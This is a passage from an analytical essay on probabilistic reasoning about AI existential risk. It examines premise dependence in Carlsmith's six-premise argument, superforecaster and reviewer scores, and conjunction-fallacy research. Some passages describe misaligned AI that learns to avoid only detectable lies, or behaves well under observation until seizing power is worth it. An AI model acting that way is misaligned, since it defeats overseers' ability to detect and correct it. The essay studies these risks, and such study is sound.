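Suppose again that there are a hundred equally likely futures and that alignment is hard in fifty of them. Let the second premise be that developers release very capable systems quickly, without waiting for strong evidence that they are safe. If alignment is easy, the systems behave well and developers have little reason to wait, so suppose they release them quickly in 45 of the fifty easy futures.

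In forty of the fifty hard futures, early systems misbehave in ways that everyone can see, and frightened developers go ahead in only eight. In the other ten, the difficulty stays hidden, so developers see the same good behaviour as in the easy futures and go ahead in nine.

Developers therefore release systems quickly in 45 + 8 + 9 = 62 of the hundred futures, a marginal probability of 62 percent. Multiplying this by the 50 percent chance that alignment is hard gives a naive product of 31 percent. But alignment is hard and release is quick in only 17 futures, so the naive product is nearly twice the true figure. In 45 of the 62 quick-release futures, alignment was easy and developers had no need to hold back, so multiplying by 62 percent overstates how often they release quickly when alignment is hard.

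The error can reverse if the second premise is instead that developers quickly release an *unsafe* system. Suppose all 17 quick releases in the hard futures are unsafe, but only one in ten of the 45 in the easy futures is. The marginal probability of an unsafe release is then 21.5 percent, and the naive product is about 11 percent, well below the true 17. Developers' caution has reduced unsafe releases in the hard futures from the 45 that would have happened if no trouble had been visible to 17. But unsafe releases are still much more common there than in the easy futures, so the dependence is positive.

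Carlsmith's fourth premise, the trillion dollars of damage, resembles this second version because such damage is unlikely if alignment is easy. Caution weakens the positive link between alignment difficulty and such damage but probably does not reverse it.

An estimate like Carlsmith's can still be too high if the conditional scores leave out how developers and regulators might become more cautious. Suppose a scorer judged them only by their present behaviour, and so put 90 percent instead of Carlsmith's 65 on high-impact failures, and 80 percent instead of his 40 on those failures growing into the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith's total would rise from 5.1 to 14.2 percent.

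### Bentham's Bulldog and the 60 percent shutdown

The 2.6 percent estimate by Bentham's Bulldog depends heavily on his fourth stage, the 60 percent chance that a near-miss leads people to shut the AI down. Without that stage, his total would be 6.5 percent. In the passages that Harms quotes, the blogger argued that before an AI could defeat humanity, it would have to pass through stages where it had similar desires but could not fulfil them. At some point it would try something sinister and fail. As a precedent for a shutdown, he said that after the Chernobyl disaster, countries shut down nuclear energy despite its very low risks.

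Harms agreed that AI would be frightening for a period before it was able to take over, but he doubted that the fear would move enough people in time. He said he was already frightened by the signs he saw, but didn't expect the technology investor Marc Andreessen ever to be worried enough to want a global ban. For the fourth stage to prevent catastrophe, he said, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban a technology that already exists, more or less permanently. The blogger himself had pointed out that five steps with an 80 percent chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Harms cited this point against the 60 percent, which he called "insanely overconfident".

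But Harms's argument has the same weakness he criticised in the blogger's. His five steps are probably positively dependent, since a more frightening AI is harder to overlook, and an alliance strong enough to defeat it would be well placed to enforce a ban. To reach 60 percent, the steps need conditional probabilities averaging about 90 percent. That is optimistic, but easier to believe if each success makes the next more likely. Replacing the 60 percent with one in three would raise the blogger's total only to a little over 4 percent.

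Harms also objected that the AI in this stage has to be powerful enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch and stop. When he asked the blogger for the smallest incident that would serve as a warning, the blogger suggested perhaps the first murder by an AI, or the first time an AI ran a long-standing criminal enterprise. Harms guessed that cryptocurrency scams would not count, because he thought some AI systems were already knowingly committing crimes. If people get used to small incidents, the next one has to be worse to provoke the same reaction.

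Harms replied sarcastically that the world had not closed all its nuclear plants after Chernobyl, that other plants had failed since and that countries were still building new ones. This is compatible with Carlsmith's more modest claim that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries. Closing only some reactors still reduces the risk, because a closed reactor cannot melt down, but a partial retreat from AI would help less if one hostile superintelligence could do enough damage on its own.

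Harms thought the most likely response to a disaster such as an AI-made bioweapon was that governments would shut down civilian research on superintelligence, put huge resources into their own projects, and race one another for a technology with obvious military value. If so, a warning shot would make dangerous development *more* likely, and the dependence would be positive.

Harms's two-stage alternative treats a shutdown after a warning shot as one way people might never build superintelligence. Treating the two as separate stages makes it easy to count the same caution twice. Harms pointed out that catching a scheming AI might persuade people to stop, but the blogger had already included that possibility in other stages, so it cannot also count in favour of better alignment methods.

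### Why people might not heed the warnings

Carlsmith himself thought it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying during training, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The penalties could even help it work out which lies those are.

More capable systems may also fail less often in public, whether or not anyone has aligned them, because they can better predict what people want to see and which attempts to gain power would fail. Developers might then conclude that they had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence and disappeared as the systems improved.

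Some developers may continue even when everyone knows about the danger, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or because they would accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith thought there might come a time when nearly all the responsible developers knew that existing systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances, yet others used them anyway. That would put pressure on the cautious ones to follow. Even great caution may not be enough if there are many developers. If ten of them each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. A law that binds them all, or an incident that frightens them all, would improve the odds by making their decisions less independent.

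Carlsmith compared AI with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue began to reach the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but in 2021 the problem was still getting worse. Carlsmith acknowledged that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. The people who release a dangerous system might also suffer from it, whereas a company that emits carbon rarely suffers much from its own emissions. These differences make caution more likely for AI than for the climate.

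But dangerous AI might be much harder to give up than a plane that keeps crashing, because it could work extremely well most of the time. Carlsmith imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than people, which would cooperate for food and entertainment but might seize power if they got the chance. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, people would face strong pressure to use them. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it. Even people who strongly suspected the chimpanzees were dangerous might find reasons to keep relying on them.

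If AI abilities increase very quickly, people warned by the first serious incident may have little time to change research or regulation before much more powerful systems arrive. Carlsmith noted, at Garfinkel's suggestion, that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product. Finding a reliable way to align the next system could take much longer.

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires that earlier warning shots did not prompt an adequate response, and that failure is also evidence that the world would respond badly to later threats. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with an 80 percent chance of containing any given threat, or incompetent, with a 20 percent chance. The chance of containing the first threat is 50 percent. If people fail, the probability that the world is competent falls to 20 percent, and the chance of containing the next threat falls to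 32 percent. On the other hand, a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, might move governments that had ignored smaller incidents. Carlsmith thought the world might respond adequately at that point, but that this was far from certain.

### Visible and hidden difficulty

The case for negative dependence works only if the difficulty of alignment is visible. In the earlier example, early trouble was visible in forty of the fifty hard futures. The table shows the effect of changing this share if developers still release systems quickly in 20 percent of the futures with visible trouble and 90 percent of the others.

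| Share of hard futures with visible trouble | Quick release if alignment is hard | Quick release overall | Hard alignment and quick release | Naive product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 55% | 10% | 27.5% |
| 80% | 34% | 62% | 17% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| 20% | 76% | 83% | 38% | 41.5% |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 45% | 45% |

If trouble is always visible, the naive product is nearly three times too high. If it is never visible, developers behave the same whether alignment is hard or easy, and the naive product is correct. If trouble is visible in 80 percent of the hard futures, nine of the 17 dangerous releases still come from the ten where it is hidden. The more reliably people respond to visible trouble, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from difficulty they cannot see.

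People who expect gradual progress tend to expect the difficulty to be visible, but Carlsmith described a way it might not be. To seek power in the real world, a system has to understand why power would be useful, and that may be closely related to understanding that getting caught would set it back. If a system learns both at nearly the same time, the period in which AI systems openly seek power and fail could be very short or never occur, even if their other abilities improved slowly.

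Shah had a reason to expect the opposite. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported that he thought AI systems would become more interpretable, or easier for people to understand internally, as they became more powerful. If he is right, the hard futures with hidden problems should become rarer as the stakes rise. Carlsmith expected some progress in interpretability too, but noted that companies don't need it to train larger models or, plausibly, to sell them. He also doubted that understanding a system's mechanisms would be enough to predict the behaviour of an agent much cleverer than its makers.

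Good behaviour after release may not show that a system is aligned either. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because seizing power was not yet worth the risk of being caught. Carlsmith suggested that this could change if other misaligned systems disrupted society enough to improve its chances of success. Earlier failures would then make later ones more likely, even if they also made people more careful.

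## The case that conditional scores already contain the dependence

Both opposing cases are consistent with the chain rule. The true probability of a dangerous release, given that alignment proves hard, already reflects any commercial pressure that raises it and any early accidents that lower it by making developers careful. A scorer who has written down that probability doesn't need to adjust it for dependence. On this third view, the product of true conditional probabilities is neither too low nor too high, and a wrong estimate contains a wrong score or leaves out a route to the outcome.

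The order of the premises makes no difference either. In the positively dependent pair from earlier, alignment is hard in fifty of a hundred futures, a developer deploys an unsafe system in forty, and both happen in thirty. Starting with alignment gives 50 percent times 60 percent, because a developer deploys an unsafe system in thirty of the fifty futures where alignment is hard. Starting with deployment gives 40 percent times 75 percent, because alignment is hard in thirty of the forty. Both products are 30 percent, so a scorer who gets different totals from the two orders has made a mistake. But matching totals don't show that the scorer accounted for the dependence, because someone who ignores it will multiply 50 percent by 40 percent and get 20 percent in either order.

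### Whether "fallacy" is the right word

Yudkowsky originally called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and renamed it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy" after a reader objected. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as telling forecasters first of all to multiply conditional probabilities, which is the chain rule, although the new name suggests that listing stages is itself the mistake.

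One defender of the method jokingly coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The defender conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares were right about omitted routes and weak updating, but complained that many readers had picked up the name "multiple stage fallacy" without the explanation.

Success at the earlier stages of an argument can make success at a later stage more or less likely, and a scorer has to work out which from the exact content of the earlier premises. Suppose an AI team notices a problem and fixes it, then does the same with a second and a third. This record is evidence that the team repairs faults after they appear, so we should think it less likely to prevent the fourth before it happens. If nobody can repair the fourth fault afterwards, the three successes should lower our estimate of the team's chance of handling it. A team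 that had prevented each of the earlier problems would deserve more confidence.

Yudkowsky also gave one of Kaufman's own many-stage estimates as an example of the fallacy. A reader who checked it thought its biggest fault was instead that Kaufman had given too much probability to something unlisted going wrong, an entry that critics could dispute because he had written it down. Kaufman had already revised the estimate after an earlier discussion, removing steps he thought very likely to succeed and most of the probability for unlisted failures.

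### Carlsmith's defence

In his report, Carlsmith listed the three problems that Yudkowsky had named (weak updating, middling scores and omitted routes) as risks of his own method. He answered that a direct forecast has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to be true. Someone who forecasts disempowerment in one step may have a vivid story in mind and overlook that people must build the systems, fail to align them, deploy them anyway and fail to contain them. He added that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He thought that splitting the argument into many more premises might be worthwhile, though he did not try it.

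He made a similar point to a critic of his draft who preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's approach of examining a single argument from many sides. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also contains a chain of steps: superintelligence will arrive, it may arrive quickly, a fast arrival would probably give one system a decisive advantage, alignment will be tricky, and misaligned systems will seek power. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these steps, so his readers can't tell how much risk the argument implies or how he thinks the steps are connected.

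Carlsmith added the appendix to guard against these biases. Its three-premise version merges everything after alignment difficulty into one premise, and in its two "positive" versions, each premise describes a way for things to turn out well.

| Version | Scores, in order (percent) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5.1% |
| Three premises | 65, 35, 20 | 4.6% |
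| Six premises, positive | 35, 20, 60, 35, 60, 5 | 5.1% |
| Three premises, positive | 35, 65, 80 | 4.6% |

In the positive versions, the chances of avoiding catastrophe add up. With three premises, there is a 35 percent chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, there is a 65 percent chance that alignment is not so hard, which adds about 42 percentage points. If alignment is that hard, there is still an 80 percent chance that no catastrophe follows, which adds about 18 points. The total is about 95 percent.

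### How much the restated versions test

Every score in a positive version is 100 minus the matching score in the original, so the totals had to agree. The rewording would have been a test only if Carlsmith had scored the positive premises from scratch. Someone reluctant to give extreme scores can write 80 percent for "there will be strong incentives" and 20 percent for "there won't", and the two will add up to 100 even if the right numbers are 97 and 3.

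The three-premise version could have revealed more, because it has one score where the six-premise version has three, but the six-premise scores already limit what that one score can be. They imply that incentives are strong and alignment is hard in 32 of every hundred futures where APS systems are feasible. The three-premise version makes alignment hard in 35, so only three of those have weak incentives. In the 32, the last three of the six scores give a 24.7 percent chance of catastrophe, which is about eight futures. Eight in 35 is nearly 23 percent, even if the other three futures are all safe. Carlsmith wrote 20 percent, and the difference is small enough to be rounding.

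Suppose Carlsmith conditioned too little in the longer version and should have put disempowerment at 60 percent instead of 40. The merged premise would then deserve at least 34 percent. A fresh judgement might have come close to that figure and exposed the error. But Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his probabilities consistent throughout, so his three totals count as roughly one estimate. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubted that the restatements did much to remove the biases.

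A better test would take the long and short versions from different people, or from one person who had not yet settled on an answer. The nearest examples came from his reviewers, whose estimates matched less closely. Soares's total was lower with six premises than with three, and Garfinkel's premises implied less risk than he would have predicted directly. Under-conditioning could explain both results, but two reviewers are too few to establish a pattern.

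### The exchange with Rob Bensinger

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI, challenged the total in the online discussion of Carlsmith's draft without starting from any particular premise. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe before 2070 means a 95 percent chance of none, which seemed to him a lot of confidence. The world already looked to him like it was heading for such a catastrophe. If it was, he argued, careful study should not leave someone that sure of the opposite. He therefore suspected a mistake in the method, and his first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy.

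He admitted there was an obvious reply. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours in equal numbers, a person can study it for years and still be 94 percent sure that the next ball won't be magenta. Someone could be similarly confident that a catastrophe won't happen if it requires enough unlikely events.

Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob's next prediction will be right, the world may look exactly as it would if he were about to be wrong again, so we should still doubt him. Carlsmith therefore didn't accept that a good method must assign a high probability to every catastrophe that is in fact coming. He wanted to argue about the evidence for each step.

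He did not claim much precision for his 5 percent. His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was considering. Using low scores for every premise gave a total of about 0.1 percent, and using high scores gave about 40 percent. He said he was open to 5 percent being too low, and described evidence that would raise it, such as a body of experts as well established as climate scientists agreeing on a much higher number, or a similar warning from people with a record of predicting catastrophes decades ahead.

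Bensinger also quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. Yudkowsky thought that people should not break the chance of success into many informally scored ways to fail, and that trying to compensate for the bias would not fix the result. This objection goes much further than asking for conditional probabilities, because it implies that the chain rule is true but people can't supply the numbers it needs. Carlsmith replied to Bensinger that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem, since a direct guess can hide the conditions it depends on.

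Another participant defended treating catastrophe and safety differently. They argued that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen, so the case for expecting this one rests on an argument that needs several things to be true. But they conceded that a chain of stages works badly when one cause, such as a competent group's effort, drives every stage, and agreed with Carlsmith that a forecaster should then estimate that cause directly. The chain rule would give the same answer, but only if the scorer had noticed the common cause.

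Carlsmith predicted that his strongest critics would disagree with his premise scores, not only with the practice of multiplying them. Soares's later review supports this, since Soares still reached 69 percent using the six-premise list. That result doesn't show how far Carlsmith under-conditioned his own scores, though. Updating too weakly does little to lower the estimate of someone whose scores are nearly all above 90 percent, because those scores have little room to rise, but it lowers the estimate far more for someone whose scores start at 40 percent.

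### Writing the risk without assuming independence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the 2026 paper that adds a separate term for gradual loss of control, works the third view into its formulas. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E an outcome from which humanity never recovers, whether extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

$$P(E \text{ and } C) = P(C) \times (1 - Q), \quad \text{where } Q = P(\text{not } E \mid C)$$

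Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. The formula holds whether societies that suffer such a catastrophe tend to be bad at recovering or the shock makes them better at it, because Q is lower in the first case and higher in the second. The paper says the formula needs "no independence assumption" and presents it as accounting, without an estimate.

The same paper warns against calculating Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment. Suppose these are 90, 80 and 70 percent, which multiply to about 50 percent. If every extinction also counts as a collapse, and every collapse as disempowerment, then avoiding disempowerment avoids all three, and Q is 70 percent. Multiplying would put the chance of a permanent loss at about 50 percent instead of 30. Here positive dependence makes the multiplied risk estimate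 too *high*, because any one of the three outcomes is enough for disaster, whereas Carlsmith's argument needs all its premises to be true.

An intervention can also change a conditional score by changing which catastrophes are left. Suppose that twenty of a hundred futures contain a catastrophe and five of these end in permanent loss, so Q is 75 percent. A new safeguard prevents ten of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the five that end in permanent loss. Four of the remaining nine end in permanent loss, so Q falls to 56 percent. Recovery after a catastrophe now looks less likely, although the overall risk of permanent loss has dropped from 5 percent to 4. A forecaster who lowered P(C) to account for the safeguard but kept the old Q would get 2.25 percent, a little over half the true figure.

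### What a scorer has to be able to do

Some doubts are hard to place in a list of conditional scores. Carlsmith felt that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such pictures of the future are usually wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed it with came to the subject because they were worried. He tried to reflect both doubts in his scores but didn't say which ones he lowered. A doubt about the whole picture should weaken as its parts come true. If a scorer cuts each of six scores by 10 percent, the total falls by 47 percent, and most of that reduction repeats a doubt that should already have eased once the earlier premises were taken as true.

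Middling scores distort the final estimate most when an argument has many steps. If somebody splits a proposition with a 90 percent chance of being true into twenty-four steps, the steps' conditional probabilities must average about 99.6 percent. A scorer who gives each step 95 percent gets a final estimate of 29 percent.

The defence of decomposition therefore depends on people being able to give the correct conditional probability when asked to suppose several unfamiliar things at once. Good forecasters, including the unusually accurate ones known as superforecasters, commonly break questions into parts, but that alone doesn't show that they condition fully on each part. Nobody can yet compare Carlsmith's later scores with what happens in worlds where his earlier premises are true, so the evidence has to come from questions on which forecasters gave conditional probabilities and the conditions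 were later met.

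## Whether forecasters really condition on the earlier premises

A weaker test, which doesn't have to wait for events, compares two estimates from the same person. If people update too little on the earlier premises, multiplying their probabilities for each premise should give a lower number than their estimate for the whole argument at once. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters about this, and some of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers raised it themselves.

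### The superforecasters' scores

The project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, each reviewed his report alone. They estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and gave an overall probability for an existential catastrophe in which all six held. Good Judgment later moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their judgements. Everyone could revise their answers one last time in May 2023.

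| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median superforecaster, September 2022 | Median superforecaster, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the scores above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
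| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 21. They were much less worried than he was about what would follow, and gave disempowerment only a 5 percent chance even after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to forecasters on this last premise because he considered it largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40 percent for it with his 95 would raise their product for the whole argument to 0.5 percent.

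### Why the fivefold gap is weak evidence

The final medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but the median overall probability was 1 percent, five times as high. This looks like what critics of multiplied estimates predict, though it could also come from using medians, because the person with the middle answer on one premise may be near the top or bottom on another.

Even if every forecaster conditions perfectly, multiplying the median scores for each premise can give a different estimate from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three forecasters score two premises. One gives them 90 and 20 percent, another gives 20 and 90, and the third gives 20 to both. Their products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, so the median product is 18 percent. But the median score for each premise is 20 percent, and multiplying those medians gives only 4 percent. Multiplying medians can also make the estimate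 higher. If the scores are 10 and 80, 80 and 10, and 80 and 80, the medians multiply to 64 percent, while the median product is 8 percent.

The superforecasters' figures changed direction in the same way. In September 2022 the medians multiplied to 0.9 percent, three times the median overall probability of 0.3 percent. By May 2023 the product was a fifth of the overall figure. A change in which forecasters were at the median on each question is a more likely explanation than the group updating too strongly in September and too weakly in May.

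### Comparing each forecaster's answers

Carlsmith published a spreadsheet with each forecaster's scores from September 2022, which allows a comparison that doesn't involve medians. Three of the 21 didn't give a single number for the overall probability. One of these wrote "20% or around 0%". Another forecaster answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. Of the other 17, thirteen gave an overall probability that matches the product of their own six scores, apart from rounding. The remaining four were as follows:

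| Forecaster | Six scores, in order (percent) | Product | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four forecasters gave an overall answer above the product of their scores, as the critics would expect, but two of those three answers are doubtful. AI expert 4's first four scores multiply to 2.4 percent, so this forecaster can't, without contradiction, give 5 percent to a catastrophe that requires those four premises and two more. The 5 percent may include catastrophes that happen in other ways. AI expert 9's overall answer of 15 percent is the same as their score for disempowerment, so they may have misread the question. Non-expert 1's answer raises no such problem,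 and it is less than twice the product.

Most of the thirteen forecasters whose overall answers matched the products of their scores probably multiplied the scores and wrote down the result, because the two numbers agree so closely, sometimes to several decimal places. Anyone who did that never made a direct estimate, so the match doesn't show that they conditioned well. If most forecasters were still multiplying in May 2023, the final 1 percent was also mostly a median of products.

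Good Judgment ended its survey by asking forecasters whether multiplying the premise probabilities gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given directly and, if so, in which direction. But it introduced the question by saying that some people think the method "biases towards lower numbers", because scorers condition too little or avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who was unsure might have taken this as a hint about the expected answer. Forecasters also reached the question after scoring every premise, when it was hard to form a fresh impression of the argument as a whole. Carlsmith had the same difficulty when he restated his own argument. It would have been better to ask half the group for the overall probability before showing them any premises.

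The superforecasters also gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070, and a 6 percent chance that, if it did, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, more than twice their answer for Carlsmith's six premises. Using fewer steps may have raised the figure, but the shorter version also allows 130 more years and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. It also starts from a lower probability, since the same group gave an 80 percent chance of APS systems by 2070, which need to beat people only at some important tasks. Carlsmith wasn't sure that the difference in definitions justified so large a gap.

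### What the earlier reviewers noticed

Before the superforecaster reviews, Open Philanthropy collected reviews from experts. *Reviews of is power seeking AI an existential risk* lists twelve of these experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and an academic computer scientist. Their survey did not include the question about multiplying, so the reviewers who commented on it did so unprompted. People who notice a mismatch between their product and their intuition are more likely to mention it than people who notice none, so these comments probably exaggerate how common a mismatch is.

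| Reviewer | Multiplying six scores | The other figure | What the other figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | About 2% | What he would have predicted directly |
| Nate Soares | 69% | 77% | His product for three premises |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | His estimate for any catastrophe involving AI |

The second figure is higher in every row, but only Garfinkel compared a product with a direct estimate of the same thing. A shift of 12 points per premise is enough to produce his fivefold gap, since six scores of 40 percent multiply to 0.4 percent and six scores of 52 percent multiply to 2 percent. A shift of that size is easy to miss when each premise is about a world that nobody has seen. We can therefore learn little from his direct estimate about which of his scores, if any, was wrong.

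Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022, gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 30 percent. His higher estimate of 35 to 40 percent covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not the six premises hold. The difference therefore reflects routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, and doesn't suggest that he conditioned too little on the earlier premises.

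Lifland thought that the way Carlsmith divided the argument would lead forecasters to underestimate the risk. Board game players often aim for a position from which they expect to win, even if the game isn't over. Lifland thought we should similarly ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state where dangerous AI systems are very unlikely to appear. Carlsmith's premises instead describe how a catastrophe would happen, which leads the reader to picture one system, or one set of systems, disempowering humanity. The reader can then easily forget that every other developer also has to avoid releasing a dangerous system.

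A scorer who pictures a single cautious developer might give the next premise 10 percent. But if ten such developers each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system and decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 65 percent. The scorer may have correctly assumed the earlier premises but estimated the chance that one particular developer would release a dangerous system, instead of the chance that any developer would.

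Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that he could perhaps have emphasised this more. But he thought asking about good outcomes in general was too broad, because it would bring in the misuse of aligned systems, risks unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to work out which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

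### Correlations between reviewers' scores

One critic of multiplied estimates tested whether expert reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give high probabilities to the others. The critic converted the probabilities to logits, a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100 percent, and calculated the correlation for each of the fifteen pairs among the six premises. Thirteen were positive. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, and independent of the others, thirteen or more would be positive only about 0.4 percent of the time.

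The critic told readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4 percent figure. The fifteen correlations all come from the same reviewers and the same six premises, so they are not independent, and one unusual reviewer can change many of them at once. The figure is also the probability of such a result if there were no real pattern, which is different from the probability that there is no real pattern. And the critic admitted wondering whether the result would have gone into the essay if it had pointed the other way.

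The critic also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to invent five scores for Soares, who had scored the three-premise version. The critic split his 95 percent for alignment difficulty into two scores of about 97.5 percent, and his 95 percent for catastrophe into three of about 98 percent. These scores are extremely high on the logit scale, and Soares's scores are high throughout, so adding him to a small group raises nearly every correlation.

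Twenty superforecasters gave a probability for all six premises in September 2022. I correlated their plain percentages, because a score of zero has no logit. Of the fifteen correlations, six are positive and nine are negative, though one of the negative ones is almost zero. None is much stronger than 0.4 in either direction. For example, forecasters who thought AI would arrive soon were slightly less likely than others to regard disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. The pattern among the experts may therefore be due more to the makeup of that group, which included some very worried people and some very sceptical ones, than to how people in general score these premises.

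Even thirteen strong correlations would not show that the events themselves are connected, since reviewers may score alike only because they share an outlook. The correlations matter mainly to a reader who is unsure which reviewer to believe. When reviewers who score one premise high tend to score the others high too, that reader has more reason to raise the scores for the later premises if the early ones come true.

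The same critic was 75 percent confident that multiplying conditional probabilities gives answers that are systematically too low. But the critic also said they had often seen people claim that the method's track record proves this, and had not seen good evidence for that claim.

A commenter on the essay, perhaps joking, offered a proof that splitting an outcome into six stages nearly always leads to a severe underestimate. The commenter supposed that a skilled forecaster might have a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the rest, because each new condition is harder to imagine. These figures multiply to about 8 percent, which leaves about a 92 percent chance of underestimating at least one stage. But the proof is also a six-stage estimate, so its result depends on how the stages are related. If its figures are marginal probabilities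 and one bad habit causes all the mistakes, the chance of avoiding every mistake could be as high as 50 percent.

### How people judge several things at once

A direct estimate is a useful check only if people are good at judging how likely several things are to all be true. Experiments suggest that they often overestimate this. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet gave them a 48 percent chance of winning and the single draw gave them 50 percent. They seemed to start from the 90 percent and lower it too little.

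People made the opposite mistake when one success was enough, underestimating their chances. They had a 52 percent chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, but most preferred to bet on a single draw with a 50 percent chance. Lifland's worry about many developers has the same structure, because one dangerous release may be enough. So someone judging AI risk directly could overestimate the chance that a long chain of premises holds while underestimating the chance that at least one of many developers makes a mistake.

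Bar-Hillel's draws were independent, so her participants only had to multiply correctly. In arguments about AI, one premise may change the probability of another. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), is closer to that case. They described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. About 85 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

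Professional forecasters have also made the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities.

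These forecasters had noticed a real positive dependence, since an invasion of Poland would have made a break in relations more likely, but it led them to overlook how unlikely the invasion was. Someone who reads a long report on how misaligned AI might take over could make the same mistake, because each step makes the next easier to imagine. Their direct estimate could then be higher than the product of their scores even if every score was right. If AI expert 4 meant the 5 percent for all six premises, their answers have the same form as the Linda result, because 5 percent is higher than their own probability for the first four.

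When a direct estimate is higher than the product of the premises, the scorer may have conditioned too little on the earlier premises, or a vivid story may have inflated the direct estimate. We can't tell which from the gap alone. In Garfinkel's case, the right figure might be 0.4 percent, 2 percent, or something outside that range if he made both mistakes or neither.

We can find out which method is more accurate by using both on questions that later have answers. Researchers recently did this with language models, asking them to forecast a set of generated questions with and without splitting them into smaller ones. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. Splitting the questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, or about 6 percent.

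This is evidence against decomposition being harmful in general, but we can't infer much from it about six-premise arguments, where the forecaster has to suppose several unprecedented events before scoring the next one. Smaller questions can also help for reasons unrelated to conditional probability, for instance by leading a model to consider facts it would otherwise have overlooked.

### Sceptics and arguments with many steps

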